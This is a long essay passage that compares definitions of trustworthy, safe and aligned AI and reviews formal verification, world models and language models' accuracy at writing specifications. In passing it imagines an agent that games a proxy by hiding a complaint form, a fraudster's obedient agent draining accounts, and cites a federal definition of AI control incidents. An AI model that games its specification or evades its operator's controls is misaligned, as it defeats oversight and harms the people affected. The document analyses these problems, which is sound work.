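The two senses are easy to confuse. Wing applies the Belmont principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice to AI. American researchers follow these principles when they experiment on people. Under respect for persons, she says people should always know when they are talking to a chatbot. That is a duty of whoever runs the chatbot. Her example of beneficence is a decision made by the machine itself, when a self-driving car chooses whom not to harm.

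### What makes AI "trustworthy"

Of these terms, trustworthy AI is the one governments have done most to define. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its expert group, define it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI respects all applicable laws, and ethical AI respects ethical principles and values. AI must also be robust both technically and socially, because it can do harm even when everyone involved means well. All three properties are necessary and none is sufficient, according to a passage quoted in The IT Law Wiki's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. For example, a lawful system can be unethical where the law has not kept up with the technology.

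The group then set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Well-being covers future generations and other living beings, and accountability includes a way for people to obtain redress. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

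The main American list is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It gives seven characteristics and treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the others, because a system that does not do its job is not trustworthy, however private or fair it is. Wing starts from an older list for computing in general (reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability) and adds seven properties for AI. Her list ends with an entry for properties that nobody has identified yet.

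| Subject | European Commission | NIST | Wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | technical robustness and safety | valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | reliability, accuracy, robustness, safety, security, availability |
| Human control | human agency and oversight | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Privacy | privacy and data governance | privacy-enhanced | privacy |
| Openness | transparency | explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | transparency, interpretability or explainability |
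| Fairness | diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | fair, with harmful bias managed | fairness |
| Responsibility | accountability | accountable and transparent | accountability |
| Wider effects | societal and environmental well-being | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Other | lawfulness, ethics | none | usability, ethics |

Wing's "ethical" entry is about whether people collected the data ethically and will use the results ethically. NIST has no entry for human control, but under "safe" it recommends that people be able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function.

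NIST calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so excellent security cannot make up for unfairness. It also expects the characteristics to conflict. For instance, when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST leaves the thresholds and trade-offs to human judgement in each setting. People must therefore choose specific thresholds before this list of characteristics can serve as a specification for proving that a system is trustworthy.

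Even a single entry, such as fairness, can contain conflicting requirements. Jacovi and Miller (2020) note in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers have proposed several formal measures of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them. Suppose 60% of a lender's applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 30% in group B. One measure requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Another requires the lender to make errors at the same rates in both groups, so it must approve the same share t of those who would repay in each group and the same share f of those who would not.

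Under the second measure, the lender approves 0.6t + 0.4f of group A and 0.3t + 0.7f of group B. The difference is 0.3(t − f), which is zero only if t = f. To satisfy both measures, the lender would have to approve good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so its decisions would not distinguish between them. A verifier could prove either kind of fairness for a useful lending program, but not both.

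The specification must also state where the property has to hold. Wing reports that leading "fair" classifiers stopped being fair when researchers changed the weights of the examples in the data. Fairness on one dataset is much weaker than fairness on every similar population, and "similar" needs a formal definition too. Wing notes that robustness also takes different forms. It might mean that no sufficiently small change to an image's pixels alters the answer, or that no change that preserves the scene's meaning does. The pixel version is much easier to formalize.

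### Official usage in late 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 moved trustworthy AI from guidelines into law. One of its stated purposes is the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Its preamble includes the expert group's seven requirements as non-binding principles, while the Act's binding duties depend mainly on how risky a use of AI is.

In the United States, both the list of characteristics and the name of the technology are changing. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the source of the seven characteristics, according to a notice on the document. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST still uses the word "trustworthy". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed better measurement of AI trustworthiness among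 its aims. In April, it proposed guidance on trustworthy AI for power, water and other critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term for now covers exactly the same technologies as the old legal definition, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. By the next day NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still used "AI". A credit-scoring program can now count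 as super intelligence in an American government document, whereas Yudkowsky and most other writers on Friendly AI use "superintelligence" for minds far beyond the human level.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition concerns the operator's control over the agent, not whether the operator's aims are good.

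### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers think that the term "trustworthy AI" is a mistake, because machines are not the kind of thing anybody can trust. They draw on Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". In her view, to trust people is to depend on their goodwill, so they can betray us if they fail us. Merely relying on them does not open us to betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust.

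Mark Ryan applied the distinction to AI in a 2020 article, "In AI We Trust". He considered three accounts of trust. One requires the trusted party to have certain feelings or motives toward the person who trusts, and another requires that the trusted party can be held responsible. Ryan argued that AI satisfies neither. The third defines trust as a rational prediction that somebody will perform as hoped. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan considered this mere reliance. He also feared that calling AI trustworthy would shift responsibility away from the people who make and use it.

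Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, made a similar objection in a newspaper article when the guidelines appeared. He wrote that only humans could be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and he called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The final text downgraded these to "critical concerns". His complaint about the group's politics does not depend on whether machines can be trustworthy.

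Jacovi and Miller define "trustworthy" so that it can apply to machines. Their definition uses the idea of a "contract", which is any explicit or implicit statement of what the system should do. An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model with that contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept being vulnerable to what the model does. Trust therefore requires risk, so asking people whether they "trust" a program's answers to trivial questions does not measure trust.

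The contract need not be overall accuracy. Suppose a loan program is correct for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of an equal number of self-employed ones, so it is right only half the time overall. A loan officer who knows this breakdown can tell when to believe the program and can use its advice on salaried applicants.

Trust in a system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If people trust a program because its screens look expensive, their trust is unwarranted, even if the program is good. Jacovi and Miller propose testing this by measuring how much users trust a system, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If users' trust does not change, it was not based on the system's ability to keep the contract.

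Formal verification fits this account well. The specification is a contract, and a proof gives people a reason to believe that the system will meet it. Trust based on a proof certificate also passes the test. If somebody changes "and" to "or" in the payment program, the old certificate no longer matches the program and no new one can exist, so anyone who checks certificates will stop trusting the program. People who trust the program because a brochure calls it "provably safe" will go on trusting it after the change.

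None of this refutes Baier. Jacovi and Miller acknowledge that their notion of trustworthiness differs from the one sociologists use, and they suggest that trust in automation is merely reliance if the user does not attribute intentions to the machine. Much of the dispute is therefore about terminology, and one could equally say "AI that merits reliance". Ryan's worry about responsibility remains, because although Jacovi and Miller chose the word "contract" partly to imply an obligation on the developer, their formal definition requires only that the model be capable of keeping it. The European guidelines address this better, since under accountability they require somebody to answer for the system and provide redress. A proof can complement such an arrangement by showing which promise the developer made, but it cannot itself provide redress.

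### The widening of "safe"

Engineers already had a fairly settled meaning for "safe" when AI researchers took up the word. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Harm traditionally meant harm to human health, property or the environment. No system is free of all risk, so somebody must decide how much is acceptable, and that level is different for a toy and an airliner.

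Fearnley and Habli argue that the concept has since widened in two directions. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to expand. "Bullying", for example, once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as bullying of adults at work and online, which Haslam called horizontal creep, and milder behaviour, such as unrepeated or unintended acts, which he called vertical creep.

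In AI, they find that "safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), for instance, counted discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. The concept has also spread vertically to milder psychological harms. Engineers had long worried about trauma and overloading pilots with information, but researchers now also count loneliness, low mood and dependence on a chatbot as harms.

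The quotations and policies cited as evidence for the widening show that broad uses of the word exist, but they are weaker evidence of how common those uses are, because they don't count how often people use the word in each sense. Existential risk is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, since extinction would kill people and death is the oldest concern in safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk includes more than extinction, such as the loss of human control over the future. Official usage has not widened everywhere. NIST defines safe AI as AI that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, which is almost exactly the traditional meaning, and it deals with bias under a separate heading.

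Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is good or bad on balance. A wider concept of safety encourages developers to look for harms they would otherwise miss. It also makes them specify more exactly which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The drawbacks include disputes within the field. After an international summit on AI safety in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

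Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They compare this broad conception with two narrower ones. Some researchers, among whom they include Dalrymple and colleagues, present AI safety as mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude most proposals for regulation, as well as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

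They argue that a concept of AI safety should explain what familiar research in the field has in common and help people reduce harm. On the first point, they observe that much of the field's technical work is not specifically about catastrophe. A language model can produce hate speech and instructions for making a bomb for the same reason, that its training text contained both, and similar methods apply to each problem. On the second, they argue that a research community that ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent should prevent more harm than one that automatically favours projects about future catastrophes or projects that use engineering methods.

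The explanatory argument is persuasive, but the practical one assumes that researchers can estimate reasonably well how much harm each project would prevent. Such estimates are hardest to make for unprecedented catastrophes, and a community that ranked all projects together might neglect these simply because there was no data. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic risks would still get priority whenever they deserved it, though they suspect that work on these risks does not deserve more priority than other work. Many researchers who favour the narrower conception would disagree with them about that, and a definition of the field cannot settle the disagreement.

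Their conception would exclude, for example, work on whether a government may legitimately use AI to decide asylum claims, if the question was about authority and not harm. It also defines a field of research, whereas a verifier needs a system property to check. A project can aim to reduce harm without saying what would make any particular system safe. A proof of safety has to specify which harms count, under which conditions and at what level of risk. The narrow list of life, health, property and environment is easier to write down than a list that includes democracy and loneliness.

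### Comparing the five terms

The table below compares the main uses of the five terms. "Ethical" takes two rows because its two senses call for different evidence.

| Term | What it describes | Who should benefit | What evidence counts | How much people can formalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | an advanced AI's effects or its goals, depending on the definition | humanity | outcomes, or an account of what the AI aims at | little: nobody has a formula for what is good for humanity |
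| Ethical (the machine) | how a machine takes moral considerations into account | everyone its decisions affect | its decisions and the reasons behind them | particular rules, but not ethics as a whole |
| Ethical (the people) | how people develop and use AI | users, workers, people whose data they use, the public | records, audits, conduct over time | very little |
| Trustworthy | a list of properties, some of them about the organisation | users and everyone else affected | tests, documents, audits, proofs | much for robustness and privacy, little for accountability |
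| Safe | the risk of stated harms in stated conditions | anyone exposed to the risk | hazard analysis, tests, incident records, proofs | much, once somebody has fixed the harms and the acceptable risk |
| Aligned | how well an AI's aims match somebody's intentions | whoever's intentions they are: an operator, a developer or humanity | behaviour in unfamiliar situations, study of the AI's internal workings | simple goals, but so far not human intentions in general |

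Two imaginary agents show how much the terms can differ. One belongs to a fraudster and carries out every order exactly, including orders to empty pensioners' savings accounts. The other works in a hospital. It tries to do what is best for the patients and usually reasons well about it, but about one in a hundred of its decisions is bizarre, such as cancelling an urgent operation.

The fraudster's agent is not Friendly by any definition. It is unethical in the way a computer that sends spam is. It is not safe in NIST's sense because it endangers property, and it is not trustworthy in the European sense because its actions are illegal. But it is perfectly aligned with its operator, and by Jacovi and Miller's definition it is trustworthy to the contract "do what the owner orders". A verifier might prove that it always obeys. Its thefts would not count as a control incident under the definition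 from NIST, NSA and CISA, because its operator ordered them.

The hospital agent is harder to judge. If it saves many more patients than it harms, it benefits people on the whole and so meets the 2001 definition of a Friendly AI. It also fits Christiano's definition of "aligned", because it tries to do what its operator wants, but not Soares and Fallenstein's, which requires an AI to pursue beneficial goals *reliably*. Moor could call it an explicit ethical agent, at least in the ninety-nine decisions that go well. It is not trustworthy by NIST's standard, because NIST treats reliability as the basis for the other characteristics on its list.

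Whether the hospital agent is safe depends on what the hospital lets it do. If engineers put a gate between the agent and the schedule to block any cancellation a doctor had not approved, it would stop this particular error, though the agent would be as erratic as before. A bank could similarly protect the pensioners by refusing any transfer the account holder had not confirmed. The fraudster's agent would still be perfectly obedient, but the transfers it attempted would fail unless the fraudster bypassed the gate or tricked the pensioners into confirming them.

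## Stating what is to be proved: specifications and world models

The gates in front of the hospital's schedule and the pensioners' accounts are easy to specify, because a computer can look up whether a doctor has approved a cancellation or a customer has confirmed a transfer. Most of what people want from an AI agent is harder to check. Before a verifier can start, somebody has to write the requirement as a formula and usually also describe the part of the world it refers to.

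### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Rules for agents often concern what happens over time, so people write many of them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how facts change along a sequence of states. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) uses three of its operators. G ("globally") means that something is true at every step, F ("eventually") that it is true at some step, and U ("until") that one thing stays true until another becomes true. Logical signs join the facts: & for "and", | for "or", ! for "not" and → for "if ... then".

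"Pay only approved recipients" becomes:

G (pay → approved)

In words, this rule is "at every step, if the agent pays, then the recipient is approved". An if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the agent breaks the rule only by paying an unapproved recipient. Any step at which it holds the payment satisfies the rule.

The direction of the arrow matters. G (approved → pay) means "at every step, if the recipient is approved, the agent pays". This rule requires the agent to pay every request from an approved recipient, however large, and still allows it to pay unapproved recipients.

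The correct formula is a safety property, which in this branch of logic means that something bad never happens. To exclude the useless agent that satisfies it by holding every payment, the owner can add a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually:

G ((approved & under_limit) → F pay)

The specification "At every step, if the recipient is approved and the amount is under the limit, the agent eventually pays" is too loose, because a later payment to somebody else would satisfy it. Giving each invoice its own symbols avoids this problem. For example, "never pay invoice 7 twice" becomes G (pay₇ → X G !pay₇), where X means "from the next step". On the standard reading, the formula !pay U approved, where U means "until", requires the approval to arrive eventually, so it is stronger than "do not pay before approval".

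LTL was designed for infinite sequences, but an agent's plan ends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a version for finite sequences, in which "eventually" means before the plan ends.

### Where "harm" and "benefit" resist

"Do not harm people" gives an even shorter formula, G !harm. The formula is grammatical, but a verifier can't check it until someone specifies which states of the world count as harm, and there is no list to consult as there was for "approved".

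Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether recommending a day's fasting is harmful depends on who reads the advice and what they do next, so a definition of harmful advice needs a detailed model of the readers. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People who have all the facts will still disagree about borderline cases, such as advice that upsets somebody now and helps them later. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but anyone who uses them must still connect them to facts that a particular system can observe.

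Defining harm by a proxy is risky. The hospital could define it as "a patient files a complaint". Complaints and harm tend to go together at present, but an agent that plans well might satisfy the formula by making the complaint form hard to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. So the better an agent is at planning, the more accurate its specification has to be.

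"Benefit humanity" is also hard to specify because a single good deed satisfies F benefit, while people usually mean something closer to "as much benefit as possible", which an agent can never finish doing. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude such open-ended goals from their framework because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then have no reason to do more. "At least this much benefit" would be admissible, but somebody would still have to say how to measure benefit across eight billion people. Coherent extrapolated volition was a proposal about where that measure should come from, but it did not include a formula.

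Developers could also try to learn the specification from records of human choices, but very different preferences can produce the same records. Suppose patients always choose treatment A over B and B over C. The records show this order, but they don't show whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. An agent needs to know this to decide between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. More records of the same kind would not help. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data leave some ambiguity of this sort, even in unlimited quantity.

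A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than one of its parts. For example, nobody can define correct recognition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but "the car never touches a pedestrian" is fairly easy to state in terms of positions. Much of the difficulty then moves to the world model, which has to describe how those positions can change.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier into what they call guaranteed safe AI. Under their definition, a system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

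- The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and where feasible it overestimates what could happen.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. Where chance plays a part, the guarantee may be a firm upper bound, such as "the probability of a collision on any delivery is at most one in a million". If neither is obtainable, the definition also allows an estimate of the bound that converges on the right value as the computer runs for longer. This is much weaker, because the estimate may be badly wrong before it converges. On the same paper's scale of verifiers, a method counts as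 giving strong guarantees only if it also shows how much of the space of possibilities it has left uncovered when it stops.

Some properties can be checked without a world model. A verifier can check "Pay only recipients marked as approved" by examining the program alone, because the property relates the agent's input to its output. To check "Never pay a fraudster", the verifier also needs a description of how fraudsters might get themselves marked as approved, because this property relates the input to an outcome in the world.

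The world model should err on the side of allowing too many possibilities, because if it includes everything that can really happen, whatever is true of all its possibilities is true in reality. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at one metre per second and needs a second to stop. The model allows workers to walk at up to two metres per second in any direction and to turn at any time. The gap between the robot and a worker can then shrink by at most three metres in one second, so a robot that brakes as soon as anybody comes within three metres will stop before they meet. Real workers mostly stroll along the marked paths, which the model also allows, so the proof covers them.

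A model that underestimates what workers might do gives no such protection. If it assumed that workers keep to the marked paths, a robot with a valid proof could hit a worker who took a short cut. But overestimating makes the robot less useful. If the model included workers sprinting at ten metres per second, the robot would have to brake for anybody within eleven metres, and it would hardly move in a busy warehouse.

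This also suggests a way to handle people, whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail. The world model can list things each person might do, without giving them probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against each one. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent both this kind of uncertainty and uncertainty with known probabilities. A single system can combine the two, with an exact model of its own sensors and a model of its users that allows a very wide range of behaviour.

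Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. At the bottom, developers have no explicit model or use a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are machine-learned models that human experts have fully audited, followed by models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, no world model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and in other settings they know well. For economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines will have to do much of the modelling.

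The paper's worked examples vary a good deal in how much they specify. The self-driving car gets a ranked set of traffic rules, a set of modelled driving scenarios, and a smaller core of safety rules that it must obey even outside those scenarios, which is enough detail for an engineer to start work. The household robot's specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which still needs to be formalised, and the medical agent's world model is described only as "a model of the human body". The paper presents its more ambitious examples as unrealised, and these two show how much work remains. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme took up the general approach.

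### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims

Tegmark and Omohundro made stronger claims a year earlier. They wrote that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems, and that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. The later framework, by contrast, accepts probability bounds and permissive models.

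They would extend proof from software to the physical world through "provable contracts", which are rules built into secure hardware that checks that an action complies with a formal specification before it happens. Higher-level contracts would restrict changes to lower ones, and a contract at the top might encode basic human values. For example, they imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. With provable contracts, the design program would produce only molecules that were provably safe for humans, processors would not run uncertified programs, DNA synthesisers would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off.

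They thought neural networks were too messy to verify, so they expected AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. They divided this work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones. Humans would still write the specification, with AI helping to make sure that nothing was missing.

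Their central argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true, but a proof shows only that something is impossible in a model, and a clever adversary will look for places where the world differs from the model. Their claim that proof is the only path is also weaker than it sounds. If "guarantee" means a mathematical proof, then only proof can provide one, but it doesn't follow that anybody can obtain the kind of guarantee they want.

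They are more convincing when they set "don't drive humanity extinct" aside and list easier problems. It is quite easy, for instance, to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They also propose securing cryptocurrencies, private communications and critical infrastructure. To show how poor present security is, they cite the story that the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. The story also shows what a specification can miss, because a proof that the missiles would launch only if somebody entered the correct code would have been valid for all 15 years, even though the code was easy to guess.

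### Can language models write the specifications?

Language models now write a large share of new code. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) observe in *claimcheck* that the hard part is shifting from writing a program to knowing whether it does what somebody asked. The difficulty is therefore moving to the one step of the four that Tegmark and Omohundro reserved for humans. Few people can write temporal logic, so a model that could reliably translate their wishes into it would help a great deal.

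In an August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for verified agents. Their main figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations by language models kept their meaning on a benchmark from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark uses PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, in which one file describes the possible actions and another gives the starting state and the goal. The models received the first file and an English description, and had to write the second file. A typical task describes several towers of blocks and asks for each to be turned upside down.

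Zuo and colleagues marked the answers with an algorithm that turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies but does not state, and checks whether the result matches the correct graph. This test was much stricter than checking whether planning software could solve the translated problem. GPT-4o's translations were solvable 94.4% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time, so most of them were valid descriptions of a different task.

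The range runs from 24.8%, for GPT-4o without special training, to 34.2%, for Google's small Gemma 2 27B, also a 2024 model, after Zuo and colleagues had trained it on the task. They also tested o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2. Some errors were matters of convention. The models kept declaring object types, as many published PDDL examples do, although the file they were given had no types.

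Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave about 60 Planetarium problems to three models. A model could retry a problem up to twice if its answer failed automatic checks or a language model acting as critic flagged it.

| Model | Test | Correct at first attempt | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
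| GPT-4o | full test set, 2024 | 24.8% | not tried |
| Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task | full test set, 2024 | 34.2% | not tried |
| GPT-4.1-mini | sample of 60, 2026 | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 of the sample, 2026 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | sample of 60, 2026 | 96.7% | 100% |

The sample is small and its problems were probably easier. Problems in this part of the study, which included some from another benchmark, averaged about 18 facts each, while most of Planetarium's block-stacking problems have more than 40. But GPT-4.1-mini did about as badly on the sample as GPT-4o did on the full set, so the problems cannot have been trivial. The survey's range was accurate for 2024 but is badly out of date for the best models.

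The results are less clear for problems with durations and quantities. The translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 exactly matched the reference version in at most a quarter of cases, though nearly all passed the automatic checks and the critic's review. A mismatch does not prove that a translation is wrong, since a problem may have several correct translations. Rosa and colleagues had no algorithm for distinguishing these from wrong ones in this kind of problem. The critic's approval does not prove that a translation is correct either, since the researchers agreed with only 13 of the 24 verdicts they inspected from a critic based on GPT-4.1-mini.

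In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used less tidy English. Employees of a company that tests video games wrote many of the 90 goals without having seen the formal language, and half of the goals could not be expressed in it. Six models from 2025 answered correctly 92% to 96% of the time, with refusal counted as the correct answer to an inexpressible goal. With an early version of the instructions, the models had often invented formulas for such goals. After Balyo and colleagues added an explanation of why some goals cannot be expressed, each model did this for only two to four of the 45. This error is a particular concern for anyone who asks for a formal version of "do no harm", because the invented formula will look like a specification.

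Language models have had mixed success translating requirements into temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5-mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. Long requirements were not always the hardest. All the models handled a long requirement to keep retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, because its wording followed the logic closely. But only 17% of translations were correct for a short rule that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write "if neither condition holds, the override is allowed", which is true but leaves out the prohibition. When one of the conditions holds, the first half of the sentence is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not anybody uses the override. The correct formula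 is G ((e | h) → !override), where e and h are the two conditions.

Results elsewhere depend heavily on the model and the material. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports about 95% accuracy on academic benchmarks, whose formulas are short and regular, and treats industrial requirements as the harder test. In *LTLGuard* (2026), relevant examples and a filter that enforced the grammar raised the accuracy of a small model that an organisation could run on its own computers from 7.1% to 40.0%.

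A wrong specification is dangerous because the verifier will not detect the error. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. Their benchmark includes 182 mismatched pairs of requirements and specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass verification.

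They propose a check that a non-expert can follow. One language model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second compares the translation with the request. In one case the request was to remove the first item of a list, but the back-translation described a program that removes the last item, which made the mistake obvious. On the Dafny examples this method caught 94.5% of the mismatches, slightly more than a single model that saw both the request and the specification, and it raised fewer false alarms. The advantage shrank with stronger judging models and disappeared with the strongest one.

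The risk is greater when a model can see the program as well as the request. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They asked models for specifications without revealing which programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification, but some specifications were too weak to expose the error, and others copied it. If a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the first, it will pass verification against a specification that requires the first number. More elaborate prompting did not fully fix this. The generated specifications were also worse at distinguishing right programs from wrong ones than a model reasoning about the code in ordinary language.

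Even a weak specification can find real faults. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes work in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. But a specification must meet a higher standard to justify a proof than to find some bugs. If each of ten rules has a 93% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is slightly under a half. For now, a sensible owner would have a model draft the rules and a person read each one back in English. All these tests used requests for which some expert could recognise a correct answer. They show that models are increasingly able to formalise rules like "pay only approved recipients", but nobody has a correct formal version of "do not harm people" to mark their attempts against.

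### Proofs, models and the physical world

In 2024, critics of both proposals objected mainly that proofs are about symbols, while AI systems act in a physical world that no set of symbols fully captures. Their leading example was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check that the software on board would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proofs did not cover parachutes, dust or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to faults in programs and software. Even if verification had removed all of those faults, the failure rate would have fallen only from about 50% to about 40%.

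The 50% figure includes decades of early attempts, so it is a poor guide to a modern lander's chances. Saving ten missions in a hundred would also be well worth doing. But the example shows how narrow the theorem was, and anybody who heard that the lander was "formally verified" could easily have missed this.

The critics also argued that the gravest threats are too complicated to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would apparently require simulating its effects in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated. Proving that a chatbot never misinforms anybody looks even harder, because its answers may end up in a speech or a message to a stranger, and it is unclear whose minds the model should include.

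A good model also needs good data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce more than a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells.

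Some defenders replied that the physics of everyday life is already known, since current theories appear to account for everything outside black holes and the early universe. This knowledge does not help a verifier much, because nobody can calculate from quantum field theory how water freezes under pressure without using experimental data, and a verifier would need to calculate far more than that.

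Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model weakens the guarantee rather than making it false. Second, an AI is seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

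The last answer is right, though it shows only that rival methods are no better. The first works as long as people know how uncertain they are. The second is the weakest, because an attacker needs to model only one route to disaster, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. The attacker's model can also be an inscrutable neural network, but a verifier needs a model that people can check.

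The best reply to the critics is to prove narrower claims. They imagined a DNA synthesiser with a proof that nothing it makes could ever hurt anybody. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as an easy early target, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That proof requires the list and a model of the machine, but no simulation of how its products affect people. Their other early targets include computers that nobody can log into without credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place, stop after a certain time or can be switched off remotely. Engineers can also design such devices with verification in mind, which makes the proofs far easier than they would be for a device designed without it.

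Proving that a program is secure requires a model of that program, but proving that it will never damage anything else requires a model of everything else, including undiscovered faults in other people's computers that a harmless-looking series of requests might trigger. Narrow properties mostly avoid the second kind of proof but leave gaps. A synthesiser that refuses every listed pathogen might still make a new one, and an AI that cannot break into existing infrastructure might build its own.

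The critics also raised a difficulty that applies even to narrow properties. A buyer who checks a proof about a DNA synthesiser still doesn't know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof and has no hidden switches or manufacturing defects. Finding out requires inspections, which need continuing access and a good deal of trust. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for hardware that reveals tampering, which would reduce the need for inspections, but somebody would still have to inspect the factory.

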